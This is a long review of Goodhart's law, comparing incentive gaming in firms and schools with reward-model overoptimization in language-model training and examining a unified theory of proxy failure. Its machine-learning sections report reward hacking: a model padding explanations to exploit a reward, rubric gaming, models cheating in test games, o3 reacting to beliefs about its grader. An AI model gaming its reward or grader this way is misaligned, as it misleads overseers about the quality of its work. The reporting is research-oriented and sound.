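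To compare studies, Abeler and colleagues put reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest payoff available. The average report was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Each additional dollar lowered the average report by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within them. Over the full $50, these slopes would add up to a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15, so a moderate effect is possible, but neither would bring the average report close to 1.

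*The truth about lies* (2019) pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty, covering 44,050 choices. It found that higher payments increased dishonesty in games where one player can deceive another, but not in solitary tasks such as reporting a die roll.

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why people hold back from lying, and concluded that they want both to be honest and to look honest. In one, participants drew a number from 1 to 10 and took that many pounds from an envelope. They took less when a computer had recorded their draw, even though the experimenters could not link the record to a name. In another, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points when the chance of a high-paying draw went from 10% to 60%, which made reporting one less suspicious. How a lie would look affected participants in these experiments far more than the size of the payoff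 affected those in the pooled studies.

### How both findings can be right

The simplest explanation is that laboratory stakes are too small to reach most people's price. Suppose 20% of people will lie for any amount, 60% never will, and the other 20% have prices spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. At a stake of $1, 20% of people lie. At $50, 20.1% do, a difference no experiment could detect. At $5,000, 30% do. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how such prices are distributed, but they show that lying could stay flat between a few cents and $50 and still rise markedly at stakes the size of a salesperson's commission.

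Thresholds further concentrate the incentive on people just short of them. An employee who receives $1,000 for reaching 100 sales gains nothing from one more sale at 80 and $1,000 from one more at 99. The same plan puts no pressure on some people and a great deal on others, so its average payout is a poor measure of the pressure on either group. In Chicago, teachers cheated most for pupils in the second-lowest quarter of the national ability range, just below the norm that counted for probation. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms who were close to their own quotas. Such managers have a reason to keep poor performers and lower those employees' targets, and Benson attributes 13–15% of these decisions to that incentive.

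Deadlines work the same way. Gibbons cites the food company Heinz, whose division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services. A bonus that rises linearly with results removes the incentive to move a sale from one year to another, since the sale adds the same amount to the bonus in either year. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) proved that a linear contract can maximize the employer's profit when an employee can gamble with results at no cost, provided that the employee is indifferent to risk and cannot be made to pay the employer.

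The chance of getting caught can outweigh the size of the reward. Let B be the gain from cheating, q the chance of discovery, L the loss if discovered and m the moral cost. Cheating pays if

(1 − q)B − qL > m

If an employee would gain $1,000 by gaming a measure undetected and lose $20,000 if discovered, a 2% chance of discovery leaves an expected gain of $580, leaving aside any moral reluctance. At a 5% chance, the employee would expect to lose $50. Organizations that raise the stakes often also tighten their checks, so gaming could hold steady or decline as incentives grow. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy reported in 2017 that lying did increase with the payoff when participants had no reason to fear exposure.

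Much gaming also involves no lie. A salesperson who closes a deal in March rather than April has broken no rule and can think of it as good service, whereas someone who reports a six after rolling a two knows they have lied. Abeler and colleagues accept that people may find it easier in real life to exaggerate and still feel honest. Their results therefore apply better to altered answer sheets than to discounts.

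Averages can hide a small group who respond strongly. Chicago classrooms that cheated on one subject were about ten times as likely to cheat on another as classrooms with no other sign of cheating. Organizations can also attract such people. Kwak thinks companies design commission plans for salespeople who care only about their own pay, and that these plans then tend to attract people like that. The experiments in the meta-analysis prevented such self-selection, because participants could not choose to take part after learning the rules. Abeler and colleagues warn that a policy relying on honesty has to withstand it.

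### Too few levels of pressure

Few studies vary the strength of an incentive over a wide range while also measuring the true goal.

| Study | How the incentive varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Levitt | before and after two policies | cheating |
| Larkin (2014) | from deal to deal under one commission plan | timing, discounts and lost revenue |
| Burns and Kedia | from CEO to CEO | misreporting |
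| Pierce | bonus before or after, same amount | sales |
| Abeler and colleagues | from cents to $50 | exaggerated reports |

The experiments on lying have the widest range of stakes, but the task has no purpose beyond the report, so lying cannot damage a further goal. The dealership trial measured the goal at only two levels of pressure, which is too few to reveal a peak between them. If a company sells 3% more cars with a large bonus than with none, sales may have risen steadily with the bonus, or a bonus half the size might have raised them by 6%.

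The cost of a reward can also be a poor measure of the pressure it creates. At the vendor in Larkin's gold-star study, the top tenth of salespeople each year received a star on their business cards, an email of praise from the CEO, and a short trip that cost at most $2,000 per person. Salespeople close to qualifying behaved as if this were worth about $27,000 in commission, more than ten times its cost, and some closed deals early, at a lower commission, to get it.

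## How overoptimization grows in machine learning, and whether the curves match

AI researchers can increase the pressure on a proxy in dozens of small steps, starting from the same model each time and measuring the goal at every step, which no employer can do with staff. As the pressure increases, performance on the goal often rises and then falls. The organizational studies had too few levels of incentive to reveal this pattern. But most of the AI experiments use a stand-in for the goal, and some of the recent ones show no fall.

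### A large model in place of human judges

Paying people to judge answers at every level of optimization pressure would cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers from a language model and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the scores so that the average answer before optimization scores 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1.

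Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. This is a convenient unit because KL divergence grows with the square of a shift in behaviour, as in the example of the confident-sounding answers. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the early rise, and β controls the later fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

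The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The score there is 1.25, and the KL divergence is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The score returns to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With these values, best-of-n can easily go far enough to make the gold score fall, but in practice it can't push the score below its starting value of zero.

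The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), at a height of βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak height is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If β is 0.35 instead, the peak height is 2.2, at a KL divergence of 41. A small error in estimating β can therefore greatly change the apparent stopping point.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score declined. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. More training data also helped, but proxies of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

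Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since proposed one. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They also proved, for an idealized model with normally distributed gold scores, that the gain over the starting point cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

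where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, quadrupling the KL divergence doubles the ceiling, which fits the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. After that only more data can raise the ceiling, and it does so slowly. In the most favourable case, where p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. The bound explains why gains level off, but a fall needs some further cause, because a ceiling that stays flat doesn't push anything down.

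The curve alone cannot identify the mechanism. Gao and colleagues suggest that β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves answers away from those the proxy was trained on. They attribute the early gap between proxy and gold score to regressional Goodhart, and say that causal Goodhart would look much the same. When a reader of the online post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doubted that the types separate neatly, the reply was that part of the regressional effect does separate cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry".

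### Newer methods and longer runs

Some later methods skip the separate reward model and directly train the language model to be more likely to give the preferred answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of three sizes and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

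Many reward models now write their verdict as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such models as judges to train other models, the writer models, in creative writing. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories but usually produced worse writers. Between their peak and the end of training, the writers lost an average of 130 Elo points (the unit of chess ratings) under reasoning judges and 60 under the others. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 68% of comparisons with the final one in the first case and 59% in the second. Larger judges helped even when they were larger than the writer. Under reasoning judges, the largest writer peaked at about step 130 and the second largest at about step 320, while the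 smaller ones were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of the writer's size, though they measured KL divergence rather than steps.

Developers also train models with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks each answer against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this training for 600 steps and had a stronger judge from another company grade the model every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points. Scoring answers on a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to about 16 points.

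All these studies use another model's opinion as the goal. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task in which they could compute the goal exactly. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out which facts decided each one. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same model for 150 steps on several rewards. Its true score at the start was 0.73.

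| What the reward measured | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exactly the facts that mattered | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs |
| The same, but treating some similar facts as interchangeable | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision | 0.67 |

The last reward, for citing sufficient facts, is easy to exploit because citing every fact always satisfies it. Late in training, the reward was 0.94, but the model cited eight facts where three mattered. Its explanations were worse than before training, so the net effect was harmful. Repeat runs confirmed the harm but not its size. The third reward soon reached its maximum, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. The second reward was also imperfect, but the true score still rose.

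### Where no downturn appears

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. That may be true of unlimited optimization, but performance on the intended goal won't necessarily fall within the range a developer uses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect proxy can make performance improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. *Better Call Reward* seems to show an immediate decline. Its legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 44% and then 33% in the first 45 steps, at a KL divergence below 0.01. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of automatic checkers, the same initial error rates could lead to early hacking, late hacking or none, depending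 on which answers the checker rejected.

Whether a curve turns down can also depend on the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on medical questions with a weak rubric judge and another with a strong one. On an outside medical test, the first peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the second was still improving at its last checkpoint. However, strong judges that graded without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained answers were more complete, which was mainly what the rubric rewarded, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

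The smoothest curves come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, which levels off as computation grows, to the share of new mathematics problems solved. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation fit very well, though they predict the results of further training less reliably for coding and planning than for mathematics. Neither formula can represent a decline. The test problems also get the same kind of check as the training problems, so an exploit that passes the check would count as a success in both. These curves are good evidence that the proxy keeps rising on new problems, but they don't show whether anything else got worse.

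A fall in reward on new problems doesn't require a flawed checker either. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the reward on new problems fell from 0.581 to 0.539 late in training, although the reward on training problems had reached 0.752. The same program scored both, so the likely cause is overfitting, meaning the model had learned the particular problems it trained on. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample.

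### Do the axes measure the same thing?

The closest equivalent of a bonus rate in training is the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, because both set the strength of the incentive, whereas KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved in response. Halving the penalty doubles the shift in the confidence example, just as doubling the bonus doubles effort in Baker's model. When optimization is measured by this weight, the results disagree. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality fell once the penalty was weak enough. When Raychev and colleagues weakened theirs fifty-fold, the best rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the weakest penalty produced the best writer.

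The vertical axes differ more, because most of the organizational studies counted gaming itself, which can rise while the goal rises too. The closest thing to a gold model in those studies is the federal test that exposed score inflation in Kentucky. That test carried no rewards and came from a separate body. Gold models are often less independent than that. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and the judges it supervised came from the same model family. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a writer model opened with the same line, which most magazine editors would consider a failure.

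Training also covers a far wider range of pressure than organizations do. The best of 60,000 answers is one that the model would rarely give if asked once, and few commission plans push a salesperson towards conduct that rare. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves might occur at levels of pressure that no organization has ever applied. Organizations might also pass the peak early, because people already know which shortcuts exist and don't have to find them by chance.

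A curve for an organization averages over people who respond differently. Suppose that at bonus rate b one employee adds b(2 − b) to the goal and another adds b(6 − b). Their average contribution is b(4 − b), which peaks at b = 2. At that rate the first employee adds nothing. A curve for a language model describes one system, but it averages over prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can be erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. Averaging can produce a smooth curve in both domains, but employees who dislike the bonus can also leave, which changes the average in a way that has no parallel among prompts.

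In the experiments on lying, moral qualms and fear of discovery held many people back. Gao and colleagues' setup has no equivalent of either, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. An employee caught cheating may lose a job, but a model whose exploit fails usually just gets a low reward for that answer, unless the developer adds a penalty. Current models do show something like reluctance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five of them in text-based games that offered a way to cheat, and instructions to obey the law reduced cheating without ending it. Cheating became more common as the games got harder, while prompts that put the model under more or less stress made little difference. These tests varied the task and the instructions for models that were already trained, so they don't show how reluctance would change an overoptimization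 curve during training.

### Two parabolas with different causes

Even a perfect match between curves would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For the salesperson in Baker's model, let d be the square root of the cost of effort. That cost is half the sum of the squared efforts, the same expression that gives the KL divergence when normally distributed features shift. The salesperson's figures then become

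surplus = 10d − d² = d(10 − d)

This is the best-of-n formula with α = 10 and β = 1. It peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, and without labels nobody could distinguish it from a curve of gold scores.

The two curves turn down for different reasons. The salesperson's value to the company is 10d, which keeps rising, and the d² is the burden of the work. In the best-of-n curve, the whole expression measures the goal, so the answers get worse beyond the peak. A customer would want the salesperson pushed past the peak, but no user would want that for the chatbot. Making the salesperson's work half as tiring would double the d at which the surplus peaks, while halving the price of computation would not change the gold score at any given d.

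The same problem arises within machine learning. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits Rafailov and colleagues' results, although the direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may instead be that a limited set of preferences leaves many solutions equally good by the training objective, some of which favour answers unlike any in the data. A plain parabola in d fitted about as well, so the results don't show which of the two 2022 formulas is right. A formula with two free coefficients will roughly fit most smooth curves that rise once and fall once.

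### What a real comparison would need

A fair test would give people and models the same task. For example, programmers and a language model could both repair faulty software and earn a reward for each automatic test that the repaired program passes. Researchers would randomly assign at least five levels of reward, including none, and classify each repair by how it was done. Experts whose judgments don't affect the reward would then decide whether the repair works. *SimHack* (2026) already classifies AI attempts this way, labeling each attempt in 325 training runs as correct, hacking or other. The organizational studies have no comparable record.

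Researchers could put people on the same horizontal axis as models by measuring how far their behaviour moves. If 10% of a company's deals closed in the last week of the quarter before a commission plan and 40% afterwards, the KL divergence for that one habit is about 0.31. Researchers would still have to decide which habits to count. Dividing behaviour into finer categories can raise the figure but never lower it, so they would need to use the same categories for people and models.

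The most informative step would be to change one condition at a time and see whether the curves move together. If the main problem is an incomplete proxy, adding automatic tests that cover more of the software should push the peak further out for both groups. If fear of discovery holds the programmers back, announcing random inspections should change their curve. If a model's behavior changed immediately when it was told about the inspections, that would suggest that it, too, was acting on what it expected the grader to see.

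## The argument that all these cases share one mechanism

Similar curves cannot show that institutions and AI systems go wrong for the same reason, so an argument for one mechanism has to start from how the systems work. The most developed one is the theory of proxy failure by John and colleagues. The team included a neuroscientist, an economist and an ecologist, who met almost weekly for over three years before they felt confident that they were talking about the same things. Their examples range from monetary policy to drug addiction and the way plants abort some of their seed pods. They accept that the physical mechanisms vary, but argue that all the cases have a common structure, which they put into three propositions:

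- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Rewarding or selecting agents on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- Proxy and goal diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains this pressure.

### Why regulators use proxies

According to John and colleagues, a regulator can rarely work on the goal directly, because it often cannot observe the goal and can never foresee every consequence of what agents might do. It also has to choose between agents. A ministry that prefers school A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, or its decisions will go in circles. Any ranking that avoids this can be written as one number per school.

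In two of the commentaries published with the article, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues and the economist Pier Luigi Sacco question whether a regulator has to be so consistent. Suppose the ministry compares schools two at a time and prefers the one that does better on at least two of three measures. The reading test ranks the schools A, B, C, the inspectors rank them B, C, A, and the parents rank them C, A, B. The ministry will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each school a single score cannot reproduce these preferences.

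John and colleagues agree that using conflicting proxies can reduce the damage, and cite reinforcement learning research in which doing so improved performance. But they maintain that any system that makes consistent decisions is in effect maximizing a single number, however many measures go into it, and that this number can fail too. Their argument applies to most of the cases. A ministry that pays schools by results must settle on one payment for each school, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer.

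In *On abstract goals’ perverse effects on proxies*, Fernández-Dols (2024) makes the more radical objection that we should not class proxies as failures or successes at all, because most are impossible translations of an abstract goal, such as justice, into a concrete measure. John and colleagues reply that a proxy can approximate an unattainable ideal, and that the task is to find out where it gives only an illusion of progress. Their reply works only if people can at least tell better from worse. We couldn't tell that a measure of justice had stopped tracking justice if we had no way to judge which of two courts was more just.

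### Where the pressure comes from

The second proposition requires that agents have something at stake in the proxy and that there be many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. A causal diagram in the article separates causes that affect only the goal, causes that affect both the goal and the proxy, and causes that affect only the proxy. In a school, these might be long discussions of books, ordinary reading lessons, and drills in exam technique. The ministry rewards high marks because it wants more reading lessons, but the reward also encourages drills, which may take time from the discussions.

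The diagram shows that schools could turn to drills, but not that they will. Suppose an hour of lessons adds one mark. A school that cares only about marks will drill if an hour of drills adds two marks, but will give more lessons, as the ministry hoped, if it adds only half a mark. The argument therefore needs a claim about how much effort each way of raising the proxy takes. John and colleagues write that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort in practice, and that complex systems are more likely to contain them. They call the link with complexity a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

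A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose a school can raise marks in two ways, only one of which helps children read, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. A school that picks the easier way will help its pupils half the time. If there are twenty ways and ten of them help, the easiest still helps half the time. But if the school uses the five easiest, there is only about a 2% chance that all five help. Complexity makes it almost certain that some effort will be wasted, but it doesn't increase the average share wasted unless it adds useless methods faster than useful ones.

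### Why nobody has to intend it

John and colleagues argue that proxy failure does not require intentions, although the words "gaming" and "hacking" suggest that it does. An agent in their sense needs only several ways of producing the proxy, which the regulator's feedback can make more or less common. It need not be conscious or even active. They borrow the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of selection by consequences, in which the results of an action determine whether an animal repeats it, much as the results of a trait determine whether the trait spreads.

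Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and newborns that arrive late die. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums reaching a pouch with 13 teats. The race to reach a teat works as a test of health, but a newborn with very strong forearms can beat a healthier rival whose body has developed more evenly. In drug addiction, the regulator is the brain system that sets priorities among behaviours, the agents are neural representations of possible actions, and the proxy is a dopamine signal that normally reflects an action's value. A drug raises the signal directly, which strengthens the connections that lead to taking it again.

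Jonathan Bartlett of the Blyth Institute objects that this equates two opposite processes. A person can choose an action for its future result, while natural selection can only favour what already works. John and colleagues answer that they meant a functional equivalence, which is compatible with such differences. Functional equivalence is enough to explain why proxy failure doesn't require foresight, but foresight does affect when the failure happens and which measures could prevent it.

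Recent work on AI systems that act for their users makes a similar case without the biology. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from agency costs, which are an employer's losses when an employee's decisions differ from the employer's own, plus what both spend on preventing this. Economists usually trace these costs to the employee's interests. According to this account, an artificial agent has no interests of its own, yet the losses remain. An agent told to resolve customers' requests quickly may close them unresolved because it optimizes the instruction as written. It may also act on information that its user never sees and would have rejected. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) agrees that such divergence does not require self-interest. The argument doesn't depend on whether current models have aims of their own, which is disputed, because it only has to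 show that the divergence can occur without a conflict of interest.

### Who decides what the goal is

The biologist Peter Nonacs argues that two of the article's examples are not failures. According to one theory, peahens that prefer large, bright tails end up with less healthy sons. He replies that a peahen's real goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, and a son with a dull tail would give her few. By that standard, the tail is an accurate proxy. Similarly, he says, a newborn marsupial's real goal is to become a mother. Selection should therefore favor the best balance between strong forearms and later survival, which is also what its own mother needs.

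John and colleagues accept his reading of the peahen but deny that any goal is the correct one. They imagine a second island where predators catch every peacock with an unusually large tail. The birds there would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average, but a theory based only on each peahen's grandchildren would leave out this benefit.

Tuomas Pernu of the University of Eastern Finland would go further and drop words such as "goal" and "agent". He describes proxy failure as two control systems joined in a loop, each adjusting to the other. For the dopamine system, he writes, addiction is a success. We call it a failure because we look at the whole person, and he thinks only a larger system like this can determine which of the two control systems is in control. John and colleagues like the approach but reply that a controller's target state is a goal under another name. They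 also doubt that the larger system should always provide the standard for failure. A company that profits from its customers' addictions is part of a larger system than any one customer, yet John and colleagues would judge it by what the customers want.

Bartlett wants an objective rule for identifying goals in nature, because otherwise researchers can invent goals to suit the case. He recommends a rule from the philosophical literature that counts a process as goal-directed if the system spends energy on it and it helps to maintain the system. This rule might settle some disputes about opossums, but it matters less for schools and language models, where the regulator can usually state its goal. People could have chosen a different goal, but once they have chosen one, it is a factual question whether the proxy has become a worse guide to it.

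### Pressure unless something constrains it

The third proposition is harder to test. If marks and reading diverge, the theory attributes this to the pressure. If they don't, the explanation can be that something held the pressure back. John and colleagues mention many possible constraints, including bankruptcy, natural selection, employees who believe in their work, and proxies so closely tied to the goal that nobody can fake them. The list is so long that a researcher could nearly always find one afterwards. John and colleagues had a similar worry, that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing".

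Claims of this form can still be good science. Physicists can say that gravity pulls on a book lying still on a table because they can calculate the pull without waiting for the book to fall. To make the same kind of claim about schools, researchers would have to estimate the pressure and the constraints before looking at the outcome. One of the theory's corollaries starts from the outcome instead, treating a lasting failure as a possible sign that the opposing forces are weak. If the failure is the only evidence of that weakness, it is circular to explain the failure by the weakness.

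Other parts of the theory make riskier predictions. John and colleagues expect divergence to be worse where regulators face little selection. A company whose sales bonuses reward worthless deals may go bankrupt, but a ministry with a bad school test will probably survive. Researchers could record how likely various private firms and state agencies are to close, then compare the results of similar bonus schemes in each. If gaming were just as common and harmful in the organizations that risked closure, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

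### The search for a common formula

In their conclusion, John and colleagues concede that formal models of proxy failure are highly specific to their fields. They say it is unclear how these models relate to each other or what a formal model of their own unified mechanism would look like. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which reviews AI research on Goodhart's law, also acknowledges this gap between fields, since its claims have little grounding in philosophy or economics.

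El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the closest thing to a common model, in which the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy. They consider their results relevant to any field where a metric stands in for a more complex goal, including public policy and education. Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the approach to discrepancies that depend on the goal, again without assuming any particular method of learning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) then applied it to training general-purpose AI, where the proxy is the objective that developers write down.

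This model is general because it leaves the discrepancy unexplained. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that the discrepancy's distribution depends on the training objective, the algorithm, its starting point, when it stops and the design of the model being trained, among other factors. In a school, it would depend on the questions, the teachers and what they expect the ministry to do. The mathematics shows what follows from a given distribution, but not how that distribution arises in a school or a training run.

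The model also leaves out the step that matters most to John and colleagues. In their diagram, the reward changes what agents do and therefore changes the cases, whereas the model's regulator picks high scorers from a fixed set. Suppose ability and luck each contribute a variance of 1 to marks. The correlation between marks and ability is then 0.71. If schools respond to a reward by drilling, some much more than others, and this adds an unrelated variance of 2, the correlation drops to 0.5 before the ministry has selected anyone. A formula for selection can start from the new figures, but it cannot predict them from the old ones. A formal version of proxy failure would have to derive the added variance from the size of the reward and the resources drilling requires. Hennessy and Goodhart's models of lenders and borrowers do something like this, but only for agents who respond to a published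 formula.

### One mechanism or at least four

Manheim and Garrabrant count "(at least) four" mechanisms. John and colleagues see one, and in an appendix they try to fit the four types into their theory. They treat regressional and extremal Goodhart as errors of inference, because the relation between proxy and goal stays the same but the search moves to cases where the proxy is a poorer guide. They treat causal and adversarial Goodhart, which they regard as functionally equivalent, as problems of control, because someone's action changes the relation itself. They then argue that a faulty inference also becomes causal when someone acts on it, as when a robot acts on a bad estimate and so makes the measure worse.

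This last step doesn't seem to follow, because acting on a bad estimate can produce a bad outcome without making the measure any worse. A ministry that gives a scholarship to a pupil who scored well by luck has acted on a faulty inference, but the test will be just as accurate next year.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that one of the taxonomy's categories, regressional Goodhart, is not what Goodhart's law is about. Height is an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, so the tallest person will probably not be the best player. But if average skill keeps rising with height, height is as good a guide among very tall people as among shorter ones. The post suggests reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

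The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and suggests ways to divide it. A reward may be highest for the wrong outcome, or it may be highest for the right outcome but discourage the first steps toward it. Suppose a government taxes a person's entire income at 10% if they earn up to $50,000 and at 15% if they earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $43,350. In a similar example from machine learning, a program meant to find its way around a room learned to leave it as fast as possible, because leaving ended the attempt with a score of zero and staying usually lost points. A small change to the rule would help in both cases, such as applying the higher tax rate only to income above $50,000, or adding a penalty for leaving the room. The institutional and machine learning cases match fairly closely, and neither needs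 an adversary in the ordinary sense.

In a reply to the post, Manheim said that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed further work. He also described a later paper, in which he concluded that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. The taxonomy paper already suggests this, since its adversarial agents do their damage through the other three types. "Adversarial" therefore describes who broke the relation and why, while the other labels describe how it broke. If we count only ways of breaking it, there are at most three types, or two if regressional Goodhart doesn't qualify.

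### When two mechanisms are the same

A candle and an electric torch both give light and eventually go out, but they work by different mechanisms, so a glass jar placed over each makes the candle go out sooner and doesn't affect the torch. Philosophers of science compare mechanisms in similar ways. Carl Craver describes a mechanism by its parts, what they do and how they are organized. James Woodward asks whether a causal relation continues to hold when someone intervenes on it. So if schools and language models share a mechanism, they should have corresponding parts in corresponding relations and respond alike to the same interventions, and the mechanism should stop working under the same conditions in both.

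Craver has also argued that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same kind depends partly on our purposes. Here the purpose is to learn about one domain from the other, and a common vocabulary is not enough for that. A theorem applies to both institutions and machine learning if both roughly satisfy its assumptions. The two share a causal structure if the same causes are connected in the same way, so that the same change should help in both. If neither is true, they have only the vocabulary in common.

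| Type | What institutions and machine learning share | A change that should help in both | Where the match ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | a theorem | a second measure with independent errors | a new test brings new luck, but a reward model repeats its mistakes |
| Extremal | a causal structure if resources are limited, otherwise a description | measuring what the proxy leaves out | institutions rarely push a proxy to its limit |
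| Causal | a causal structure, and the same formula in simple models | making it costlier to shift what the proxy rewards | people can respond before they receive any reward |
| Adversarial | a causal structure if the model acts on beliefs about its grader, otherwise a description | convincing the agent that inspections are likely | it is disputed whether models have conflicting aims |

The theorem in the first row holds for any noisy measure, so sharing it is not necessarily better evidence of a shared mechanism than sharing a causal structure. In the last row, different AI systems fall into different classes. Under Højmark and colleagues' method, new beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour of late versions of o3 but not of Olmo 3, so on the second criterion o3 is closer to a teacher who fears an inspection.

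Proxy failure meets the first criterion easily, perhaps too easily. John and colleagues define regulator, goal, agent and proxy by their roles, so almost any system with feedback has all four. The second criterion is more demanding. If schools have begun to drill their pupils, removing the reward should bring marks and reading closer together again, and strengthening a model's KL penalty should likewise bring its proxy and goal closer together. But removing the reward does nothing about pupils who score well by luck. The unifying theory therefore fits cases in which feedback changes behaviour much better than it fits selection on a noisy measure.

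The domains differ most on the third criterion. For companies, John and colleagues list monitoring by managers, a sense of mission and market competition as constraints on proxy failure. For addiction, they list self-control, the law and social pressure. None of these constrain a language model during training unless developers build in a substitute. A company with a badly designed bonus may lose customers even if its managers never find the flaw, but a flaw in a reward model can keep shaping the language model until a developer notices it or training ends.

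## The sceptical argument: a saying supported by chosen examples

The dispute over whether Goodhart effects have one mechanism or several assumes that measures really do tend to fail once they become targets. A sceptic can doubt that there is any such regularity to explain:

1. People retell the stories of targets that failed and seldom mention targets that worked.
2. Goodhart's law, as usually worded, does not specify how much pressure causes a failure, how large the failure will be or when it will come, so almost any outcome fits.
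3. Examples support a general rule only if exceptions could have entered the collection too, and only if some result would count against the rule.
4. So the familiar examples do not show that targets tend to spoil measures.

To see why the first premise matters, suppose governments have set 1,000 targets. If 5% of them did net harm, there are 50 bad cases, and if half did, there are 500. A writer who wants twenty examples of harmful targets will find them either way. The examples prove that targets can do harm, but they don't show whether 5% or 50% of targets do.

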